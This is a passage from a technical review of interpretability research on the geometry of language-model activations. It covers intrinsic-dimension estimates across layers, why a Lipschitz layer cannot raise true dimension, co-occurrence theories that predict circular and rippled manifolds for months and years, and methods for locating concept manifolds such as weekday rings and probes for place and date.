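Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as an abstraction phase, in which a model moves from the surface of a text to its grammar and meaning. They support this with probes trained on each layer. The probes' accuracy at recovering sentence length dropped sharply around the start of the peak, while their accuracy at detecting swapped words or words that did not fit was highest within the peak. Passages that were neighbours in one model's peak layers also tended to be neighbours in another model's.

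Models whose peak came earlier predicted the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. The 15 points behind that figure come from five models measured on three collections each, so it is closer to a comparison of five models.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models. In most of them, the hump in estimated dimension peaked near the layer where a confident answer first appeared. The hump was clear in the output of each layer's feed-forward part, but more gradual in the running total to which the layers add those outputs. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that a layer's estimated dimension corresponds closely to how well its activations predict people's brain responses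 to language.

Researchers agree less about where meaning appears. Valeriani, Doimo and Cuturello (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, concluded that it is best expressed after the first peak, where the estimate reaches a low point. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from differences in method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours. The probing results would be just as interesting if the peak were unrelated to the number of variables.

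### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer prove that a layer cannot increase the dimension of its input. A function f is *Lipschitz* if some constant L limits how far it can stretch distances:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Matrix multiplication, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz functions.

As in the definition of pointwise dimension, let p(r) be the probability within distance r of x, and let q be the same quantity around f(x) after the layer. Every point within r of x lands within Lr of f(x), so

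q(Lr) ≥ p(r).

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lr), which is negative for small r, reverses the inequality:

log q(Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log p(r) / (log r + log L).

As r shrinks to zero, log L becomes negligible compared with log r. The left side then tends to the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side to the pointwise dimension before it. The layer therefore cannot increase the pointwise dimension of the data, even if it bends, folds or stretches it.

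Neighbour-based estimates can rise from one layer to the next, although the theorem shows that the true dimension cannot, so the two do not always move in the same direction. This contradicts the usual defence of these estimates, which was that their downward bias in high dimensions is consistent enough for comparisons between layers to remain valid. The problem remains if the data lie on a union of manifolds, because the theorem applies to each manifold separately and estimates for single ImageNet categories also rise.

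Standard attention, which moves information between tokens in a language model, is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, though not on unbounded ones. The bounded case is enough for the proof.

A bigger gap is that the theorem relates a layer's output to the layer's entire input, whereas transformer profiles usually follow a single position. Schulte and Rügamer's own profiles of vision transformers use an extra position whose starting vector is the same for every image, so its dimension is zero at the input and can rise as soon as attention brings in information from the image. The last token of a language model also gains information from earlier tokens at every layer, so its dimension can rise without contradicting the Lipschitz argument. For text, Schulte and Rügamer can still argue that the strict dimension is zero at every layer. The theorem applies in full to image classifiers when researchers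 record the whole layer, as Ansuini and colleagues did.

### What makes the estimate rise

TwoNN, the MLE and Gride all use ratios of neighbour distances. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2. The TwoNN formula for this one point gives

1 / ln(1.2/1.0) = 5.5.

If a layer adds 3 to both distances, they become 4.0 and 4.2, and the estimate is

1 / ln(4.2/4.0) = 20.5.

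The distances to the two neighbours still differ by 0.2, but their ratio is much closer to 1. Multiplying both distances by 4 would have left the estimate at 5.5, so enlarging the cloud does not by itself change the estimate.

Schulte and Rügamer measured these distances in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios shrank towards 1 and the estimates rose. In later layers the far neighbours moved away slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fell a little.

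They then looked for a cause of the rise. It could not be the number of coordinates, which is 4,096 at every layer. The average angle between activations hardly changed with depth. The activations did get longer, at about the same rate as the neighbour distances grew, but lengthening all of them by the same factor would leave every ratio unchanged. The explanation therefore depends on whether the activations grew more in some directions than in others.

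To measure this, Schulte and Rügamer used the *von Neumann entropy* of the activations. First subtract the mean activation and find the variance along each principal direction. Then divide by the total variance to get shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all the variance lies along one direction, S is 0. If m directions share it equally, S is ln m, so e^S acts as an effective number of directions. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an S of 0.33 and an effective number of 1.4. In both the language models and image networks, the entropy S rose and fell across the layers in a pattern very similar to that of the Gride estimates.

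Entropy is easier to interpret than the dimension estimates because a layer can raise it by spreading variance over more directions. However, entropy does not measure intrinsic dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, but points spread evenly around it have equal variance in two directions, so e^S is 2, the dimension of their span.

The spread of variance also cannot fully explain the estimates. Ansuini and colleagues generated random Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations, and therefore the same entropy, as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. TwoNN gave a far higher estimate for these data than for the real activations, and the estimate kept growing with the sample size. Neighbour distances evidently reflect curvature or clustering that the entropy does not measure.

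### What an estimate can measure at finite distances

The theorem is about distances that shrink to zero, but an estimator uses the gaps between actual data points, so its estimate can rise even when the dimension stays the same. The earlier example (a, b/1000) shows this when it is the input to a layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000. This layer is Lipschitz, and the data are two-dimensional both before and after it. But with 100 data points, the average gap along a is 0.02, while the second coordinates differ by at most 0.002, so TwoNN gives a value close to 1 before the layer. After the layer, the points fill a square and TwoNN gives about 2.

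The estimated dimension is wrong, but it correctly reflects that b now matters at the distance between neighbours. The estimate was also wrong in the MNIST experiment with added brightness. It dropped from about 13 to 3 at the input, even though adding a variable to the data cannot lower their true dimension. The differences in brightness were so large that each image's neighbours were mostly images of similar brightness, whatever digit they showed. Ansuini and colleagues think the estimate then rises because early layers remove this irrelevant variation. If so, the network is compressing the data by becoming less sensitive to brightness, even as the estimated dimension rises.

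What an estimate measures also depends on how the inputs cluster. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, assembled sets of N = 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number n of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Each noun then has N/n passages. Vectors for the same noun cluster together, so if the neighbourhood size k is smaller than N/n, all k neighbours can belong to one noun. The estimate then describes how that noun varies with its context. If k is larger, the neighbourhood has to include other nouns, and the estimate begins to describe how the vocabulary is arranged. The change should start at

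n = N/k,

which is 78 nouns for k = 128. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matched the results in all eight models.

Comparing the dimensions of two word classes can give the wrong answer when k is larger than the number of passages per word in one class and smaller in the other. In Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to have a much higher dimension than prepositions. But the noun sample had more than 2,600 different words with about four passages each, while the preposition sample had about 43 words with an average of more than 200 passages each. With k = 128, the noun estimate measured variation across many words, while the preposition estimate measured variation within single words. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

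The hump in the middle layers passed this test because it appeared on both sides of the transition. Sets of passages near the transition also had a sharper peak in the last layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. Clusters of the same noun loosen towards the output, so a fixed k can describe single words in the middle of a network and the wider vocabulary at the end. Cheng and colleagues also saw a smaller second peak near the output of all their models. Future work could check whether it has the same cause.

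The shape of a profile is much more reliable than its height. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) compared three estimators on four image classifiers, and all three gave estimates that rose and then fell across the layers. One estimator matches the data to simulated samples of known dimension. Its values at the peak layers were 115 to 248, but 17 to 37 when the average angle between neighbours also had to match. Because all three estimators use neighbour distances, their agreement on shape is weaker support than agreement between three separate methods would be.

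### Dimension and direction

Even if we measured a layer's dimension correctly, we would not know whether the layer is useful for a task. A layer that outputs a and a layer that outputs b both have dimension 1, but if the label depends only on a, only the first can support a correct answer.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension of activations across the layers of 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model questions with correct and incorrect answers and tested how well a classifier could use the activations to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The estimated dimension fell from 20–55 in early layers to 8–12 at the layer where classification worked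 best. Lower dimension was associated with better classification, but the correlation was only −0.43, which accounts for 18 percent of the variance.

Cho and colleagues conclude that orientation, the directions in which the activations vary, matters more. When they used the labels to choose directions, two to eight were enough, and adding more made classification worse. Directions chosen without the labels did worse in every model. Because this is a comparison between methods, it does not give a percentage for orientation to compare with the 18%.

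Their most striking evidence comes from testing classifiers on a different set of questions. Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another set, HaluEval. Retraining on HaluEval raised the AUC to 0.99, and the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. Both sets had a clear signal, but the signals lay in different directions, which a dimension estimate could not have shown.

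This is consistent with the correlation of 0.94 in image classifiers. Ansuini and colleagues compared fully trained networks on the task they were trained for, at the layer just before the output, whereas Cho and colleagues looked for a property that language models are not directly trained to report.

### What a layer profile may be used to claim

A layer profile can support the claim, for example, that for a given set of inputs and range of neighbours, the estimate rises between layers 2 and 10 of the trained network but not in an untrained copy. That is good evidence that training rearranged the activations. Anyone making the claim should also give the estimator, the number of inputs, the token position and, for text, how many inputs end in the same word. A profile is also a quick way to choose layers for closer study, as Cheng and colleagues did with their probes.

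The height of the peak is not a reliable count of the variables a network uses. A fall in estimated dimension does not show that the network has lost information, because shrinking a direction can lower the estimate as much as removing it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, probes became much worse at detecting which words a passage contained as the estimate rose, and better again after the peak. Information about the words was still available somewhere in the network, perhaps at earlier tokens, where attention could retrieve it. Plotting entropy alongside dimension would show whether variance spread over more directions at the same layers, but neither curve can identify the variables involved or the shape they trace.

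## Predicting a concept's shape from the statistics of the data

Researchers usually find the shape of a concept manifold by plotting activations, and they can easily see a pattern that isn't there. Seven points in a plane have 360 possible orders around their centre, if clockwise and anticlockwise count as the same. So anyone who looks through a few hundred planes should expect to find one with the days of the week in order, even if the network doesn't represent that order. Predicting the shape in advance makes this kind of mistake much less likely, because the prediction fixes which components to plot and what curve the points should follow.

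Predictions also help with interpretation. If word counts in ordinary text already imply a circle of months, a circle in a language model is evidence that the model learned those counts, but not yet evidence that it calculates with months. Karkada and colleagues made such predictions possible with formulas for the curves of cyclic concepts, such as months, and open sequences, such as years.

### From word counts to vectors

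The theory is about word embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur close together. If words fell independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Two words that occur together twice as often as they would by chance have M = 1/1.5 = 0.67. Words that occur together as often as they would by chance have M = 0, and words that never occur together have M = −2. When the frequency is fairly close to chance, M is close to ln(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), which is 0.69 for the first pair.

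In 2025, Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese had shown that word2vec, the method behind the famous word vectors of 2013, approximately searches for vectors whose dot products match M. The best match comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue λ. An embedding with d coordinates uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and word i has the coordinate

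√λ · v(i)

along eigenvector v. If the embedding has enough coordinates, we can predict the shape of a family of words, such as the months, from the eigenvectors of that family's block of M.

### Why months form a loop

Suppose that M depends only on the interval between two months, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. Write C(d) for the value at an interval of d months, counted around the year, so that C(d) = C(−d). Now multiply M by a wave that completes n cycles a year, cos(2πnj/12) for month j. Substituting j = i + d gives

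Σⱼ C(j − i) cos(2πnj/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12)] · cos(2πni/12).

The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d). The bracket is the same for every month i, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Symmetry alone therefore produces the waves, and C affects only their sizes.

A cosine and a sine of equal size trace a circle. The months have five such pairs, with one to five cycles a year, plus a single wave that alternates from month to month. The months therefore lie on a closed curve that has intrinsic dimension 1 and generally spans 11 dimensions.

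In Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially with the interval. Put the year on an axis from −1 to 1 whose ends meet, and let s be the width of the exponential. For many evenly spaced values, the amplitude of the nth pair is

aₙ = √(2s / (1 + s²π²n²)).

A width of s = 0.5 is a quarter of the year, so the excess co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months. The actual factor is slightly smaller because each month is also near the months of the previous and following years.

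| Cycles per year | Amplitude for s = 0.5 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 8% |

The exact formula for twelve months gives nearly the same amplitudes, 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23.

A plot of the top two principal components shows only the first pair, so it looks like a circle. The third component has two crests and two troughs a year, which bends the circle into a saddle that researchers call a "Pringle". Later pairs add smaller and finer ripples. Modell and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that the rings of days and months in Mistral 7B rise and fall along a third component, which earlier two-dimensional plots had left out. Under the exponential formula, the ripples are never negligible, because the first pair accounts for at most about 61 percent of the variance, however wide the exponential is.

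### Why years form a rippled curve

Years do not wrap around. The eigenvectors are still waves, but the open ends change their frequencies, so the waves no longer fit a whole number of cycles or come in equal pairs. The amplitude formula stays the same, except that each wave's frequency k replaces πn.

For s = 0.5, the largest wave is sin(2.29x), with amplitude 0.66. The next is cos(3.47x) minus a constant, with amplitude 0.50, and the third is sin(5.09x), with amplitude 0.37. Between the earliest and latest years, the first wave completes about three quarters of a cycle and the second slightly more than one. Plotting these two waves against each other gives a horseshoe whose ends turn inwards, and the third adds the first ripple.

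### Checks on Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The vectors for months, for the 365 calendar dates and for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves. The frequencies and relative sizes of the waves were about right, but their overall scale usually was not. Karkada and colleagues attribute the scale error to the theory's simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

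The curve of years also has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence with other years depends on more than the interval between them. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components.

Karkada and colleagues obtained the Wikipedia vectors by computing the eigenvectors of M, not by running word2vec, so the agreement confirms that the word counts have the assumed symmetry, but not that training leads to these vectors. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the symmetry itself on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The average for each interval between months explained 87 percent of the variation between individual pairs of months.

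Language models are a harder test because they learn to predict the next token, which doesn't force their activations to follow the eigenvectors of M. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, months and years formed curves of the predicted kinds, although this comparison is mostly visual. Gemma also gave similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935. This similarity comes from their shared last two digits, which Gemma reads as separate tokens, rather than from anything to do with time.

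The approach also works for places, which are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls with distance on the map and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues varied slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia vectors and in Gemma. The researchers had to discard Gemma's largest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

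### Reading the year from the waves

A linear probe can recover the year from these vectors because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each finer wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for a periodic sequence, a probe using the r largest components can achieve a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, up to a constant factor.

They tested this on the years from 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 of them and testing it on 60 others. As the number of components r increased, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the test years fell, rose to a peak at r = 60 and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. With 60 components, the probe has just enough weights to fit 60 years exactly, and an exact fit usually needs very large weights on the smallest components. With more components there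 are many exact fits, and the fitting method gives the one with the smallest weights. Penalising large weights removed the peak. A probe for years should therefore use either far fewer components than it has training examples or a penalty on large weights.

A probe can recover the year from word counts alone, so a successful probe on a language model is weak evidence that the model has learned anything more elaborate than those counts.

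### Removing the pairs of months

If the circle came only from months appearing near each other, removing those pairings should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set Pᵢⱼ equal to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which made the whole month-by-month block of M zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting sentences would also remove some pairings of months with other words, which their edit leaves unchanged.

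In an embedding with 1,000 coordinates, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the deleted values. An embedding large enough to match M exactly would also have to match the zeros, so the recovery depends on having far fewer coordinates than words.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year. Many words are seasonal: "ski" is more common around December, "beach" around August. Suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

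P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero, falls towards the opposite season and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over t gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two peak times. The symmetry that the earlier derivation had to assume now follows from the shared season, and it holds for every seasonal word.

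A simple case shows why deleting the block of co-occurrences among the months matters so little. Suppose the excess co-occurrence of two seasonal words is c times the cosine of the angle between their peak times. With N words spread evenly around the year, the leading eigenvalue is cN/2, so the block for the twelve months has a leading eigenvalue of 6c. If there are 1,200 seasonal words, deleting that block changes an eigenvalue of 600c by at most 6c, or 1 percent. The eigenvectors hardly change, and December keeps its position because it still co-occurs with other seasonal words, such as "ski".

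To test this account, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the month pairs removed. The circle came back, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. The seasonal words were chosen because their vectors aligned with those of the months, so the result shows only that a few well-chosen words are enough. In a larger test, randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly. The evidence fits Goodfire's explanation of the circle, that nearby months appear in similar contexts, better than the explanation that they appear near each other.

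### What distance along the curve means

Modell and colleagues start from the finished representation instead of the text. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as hues on a colour wheel, and assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth decreasing function g of the squared distance d². For two vectors u and v of length one,

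‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d².

A small step of size d in the concept therefore moves the representation by √(−2g′(0)) · d. Adding up small steps gives their theorem that the length of a path on the manifold is a fixed multiple of its length in the concept. On a unit circle, for example, the similarity is cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2, so g′(0) = −½ and the multiple is 1.

The theorem is about distance along the manifold. The straight-line distance between two points can be shorter than the distance along the manifold, so Modell and colleagues measured distance through chains of near neighbours, as Isomap does. For calendar dates in a text-embedding model, this distance correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The fit was weaker for colours.

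Years in GPT-2 did not fit at first, because the curve stretched out towards the present. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the distance from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times the distance from 1900 to 1910. They chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so the fit is less convincing than if they had predicted it in advance. Repeating the test on models released in other years would be a good check.

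This finding fits poorly with the symmetry theory, in which equal intervals should have equal lengths anywhere on the curve. There is no strict contradiction, because the Wikipedia vectors come from different text, but the scale on which a concept is symmetric evidently has to be checked for each model.

The two theories also disagree about very small distances. With an exponential kernel, when d is small, similarity falls in proportion to d instead of d². The distance ‖u − v‖ is then proportional to √d, and the measured length of the curve grows without limit as the steps get finer. Keeping only the largest waves makes the curve smooth again, and the theorem then holds again on a loop. This could partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project their data onto a few components before the lengths matched.

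### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from shifts along a line to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of reversible moves such as the rotations of a sphere. They apply it, for example, to the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Moving a chord up or down in pitch, or inverting it, leaves the co-occurrence matrix roughly unchanged. A matrix that these moves leave exactly unchanged, which takes 19 numbers to specify instead of 300, explained 82 percent of the variation in the real one. The theory then predicts that the chords are arranged in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

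The night sky is another example. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two stars, the three largest components should form a sphere, followed by blocks of five and then seven components that vary more rapidly across the sphere. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of seven language models. The evidence from text is weaker. They looked for the sphere in four stargazing guides, picked from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them correlated with position in the sky. In the Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times larger, the correlation was only 0.01. A prediction can therefore fail because the co-occurrences were counted in the wrong kind of text.

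Some symmetries produce hierarchies instead of curves. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied "is-a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal, which form a tree. They assumed that words co-occur less the more steps separate them on the tree. Swapping the two branches below any word then leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, and its eigenvectors split the tree from coarse to fine. In their example, one eigenvector separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens matched this pattern much better than they did when the words were shuffled.

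### What word counts leave out

Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry. One can still compute the eigenvectors of M for such a family, as Karkada and colleagues did for the states, but there is no formula for them and no general reason to expect a smooth curve.

The theory also gives each word a single vector, whereas a language model's activation for a word depends on the context. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model the word "May" alone, its activation stayed off the circle at every layer. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", its activation moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

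Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much co-occurrence explains about these changes between layers. They predicted the average activation of 1,000 common tokens at each layer in three ways: with no context, with co-occurrence counts in place of attention, and with the model's own attention averaged over a large body of text. These are the average cosine similarities between the predicted and actual activations:

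| Model | No context | Co-occurrence | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Co-occurrence accounted for about a third of the improvement from average attention in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma. In Qwen-3-14B, co-occurrence did worse than using no context, though Adler and colleagues attribute this to a numerical instability. Even average attention describes only a token's typical activation, and much of what a trained model does depends on the particular text it is processing.

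Some manifolds represent quantities that no word names. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line along a curve, and it has to work out that number from the text it has read. M has no row for this number, so the theory as it stands makes no prediction about the curve.

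## Finding the manifold of a known concept

A concept's manifold is easy to look for when we can list the concept's values, such as the days of the week. We run prompts that name each value, average the activations for each value and plot the averages. The plot is easy to over-interpret, because almost any sequence in which neighbours resemble each other will produce a smooth arc or ring.

### The procedure

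1. Choose the values and the prompts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, put each of the seven days into 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which makes 140 prompts. Every sentence should suit every value about equally well, since a sentence about church would mix Sunday with religion. Questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" make the model use the concept, but they also push it towards naming a day. The seven days had 74 percent of the next-token probability at the answer position, against 2 percent at the end of the neutral sentences.
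2. Choose the token and the layer. The value's own token is the usual choice, because the value can be read there from the earliest layers. In web text, the ring of days shrank to about a tenth of its size at later tokens. A later token is better for a property that depends on a whole phrase. It is safest to run every layer and report them all, because picking the neatest of 32 plots gives chance 32 tries.
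3. Average over the prompts for each value. If every sentence appears with every value, whatever the sentences themselves contribute is roughly the same in all the averages, and the next step removes it. But averages hide the spread of individual activations. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* warns that averages can lie near a line even if single tokens do not.
4. Subtract the overall mean and apply PCA. If text statistics predict the shape, they also fix which components to plot. Otherwise, check which values produce the variance. For bracket depths 0 to 10 in Gemma 2 2B, the first component explains over 90 percent of the variance between averages in the middle and later layers. At layer 8, however, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical in direction and depth 0 differs, so that component may mostly separate depth 0 from the rest.
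5. Fit a curve or a surface. Gupta and colleagues used a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through the seven averages. It would do so in any order, so a perfect fit means nothing. They therefore checked that the shortest closed route through the averages visits the days in calendar order, which has a 1 in 360 chance of happening by luck. For many noisy values, a smoothing curve that need not touch every average is better.
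6. Test the curve. Run new sentences, find the point on the curve nearest to each activation and compare it with the true value. If the concept has enough values, leave some out of the fit and predict where they will fall.

### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues did not start from the days when they found the ring in GPT-2. They sorted the directions of a sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters and looked for clusters that do not split into simpler parts. They computed two scores on planes of principal components:

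- The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the plane's two coordinates over 1,000 rotations. Mutual information is zero when knowing one coordinate does not help to predict the other. If the plane combines two independent features, some rotation brings the index close to zero.
- The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. If the plane combines two features that never occur together, many points have a value of zero for one of them and lie in such a band.

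A ring does well on both scores because its two coordinates depend on each other at every rotation and no narrow band holds most of its points. Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters by the two scores combined, and the cluster for days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th.

Neither score uses the names of the days, so swapping Tuesday and Friday would leave both unchanged. The order of the days is separate evidence, and Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this order is the interesting part of the finding. The post also suggests a streetlight effect, in which researchers notice flat circles because they are easy to plot and may be missing other arrangements.

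Engels and colleagues then used labelled prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days formed a ring in the top two principal components of the activations at the day's token, at many layers. They located the ring by fitting a *circular probe*, a linear map from the top five components to the point (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7) for day j.

A good fit from such a probe is weak evidence of a ring. Even if the averages for the seven days pointed in unrelated directions, they would span six dimensions after centring, and five of those six would explain on average 5/6 of the variance of any circular target, whatever the order of the days. Two components would explain only 1/3 on average, so a ring in the top two is much stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues used the probe mainly to choose where to intervene on the activations, and intervening is a stronger test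 than the probe's fit.

Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems. GPT-2 also has the ring but solved only 8, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the ring without being able to do the arithmetic.

It is less clear whether the arcs between the days represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with 22 clock times. The activations shifted in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The plane of the ring contained only 0.2 percent of the variation between clock times.

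Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations along the arcs either. The activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. That fits their evidence, but days are discrete, so the result may not extend to a continuous concept such as colour.

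Gupta and colleagues' experiment on web text shows why matched sentences matter. In excerpts ending in a day of the week, activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of a radius apart. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, because the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

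### Places and dates

Averaging per value does not work for a concept like latitude, because most values occur only once. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, instead trained linear probes to predict coordinates and dates directly from activations. They ran the names of places, people and works, and also news headlines, through Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the last token of each. These are their results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

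| Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Ranking error | Ranking error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
| US places | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| New York City places | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
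| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

R² is the share of the variance that the probe explains for names outside its training set. The ranking error for a given name is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own predicted position is, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The last column addresses the serious objection that the model may store only which country a place is in, as one direction per country. A latitude probe could then add up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude, and put every town at the centre of its country. The R² would be high, but the map would come entirely from the country labels. Such a probe could not place towns in a country missing from its training data.

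Holding out a whole country roughly doubled the error, but it stayed far below 0.5. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model stores location itself, because larger groupings such as continents could have the same effect. The results for dates are stronger, since holding out a century or a decade made little difference.

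### Estimating the curve and its features together

A latitude probe can find only latitude, even if the activations encode other functions of location more accurately. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats the functions themselves as unknown. The method, called the Manifold Probe, assumes that an activation x is the sum of a point on the manifold and everything else the model represents:

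x = φ(z) + η,

where z is the concept's value, such as a release date, and η is independent of z. It then looks for a feature f(z) that a linear probe w·x + b can predict well, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The second term penalises large probe weights, and the third penalises features that bend sharply. Modell also requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution.

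The fitting alternates between two regressions. The first holds f fixed and trains an ordinary probe to predict f(z) from the activations. The second holds the probe fixed, fits a smooth curve to its predictions as a function of z, and rescales that curve to give the new f. Repeating these steps converges to the best feature. The next feature must be uncorrelated with the first, and the search continues until the probe can't predict any further feature on test data.

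A last regression finds the direction uₖ along which the activations vary with each feature fₖ. The estimated manifold is

φ̂(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + ….

If evenly spread angles lie on a circle in a noisy activation space, the method should find two features, cos z and sin z (or a rotation of them). Higher-frequency functions such as cos 2z are not linear functions of a point on the circle, so the search stops and the formula returns the circle. A standard probe for the angle itself would do badly, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0.

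Modell tested the method on Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and holding out half of each set for testing. For dates, the best feature was almost exactly the year, and the method predicted it about as well as the direct year probe did at every layer. For places, the best feature was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Many weaker features were also readable, so the manifolds bend through more dimensions than a year or latitude probe reveals.

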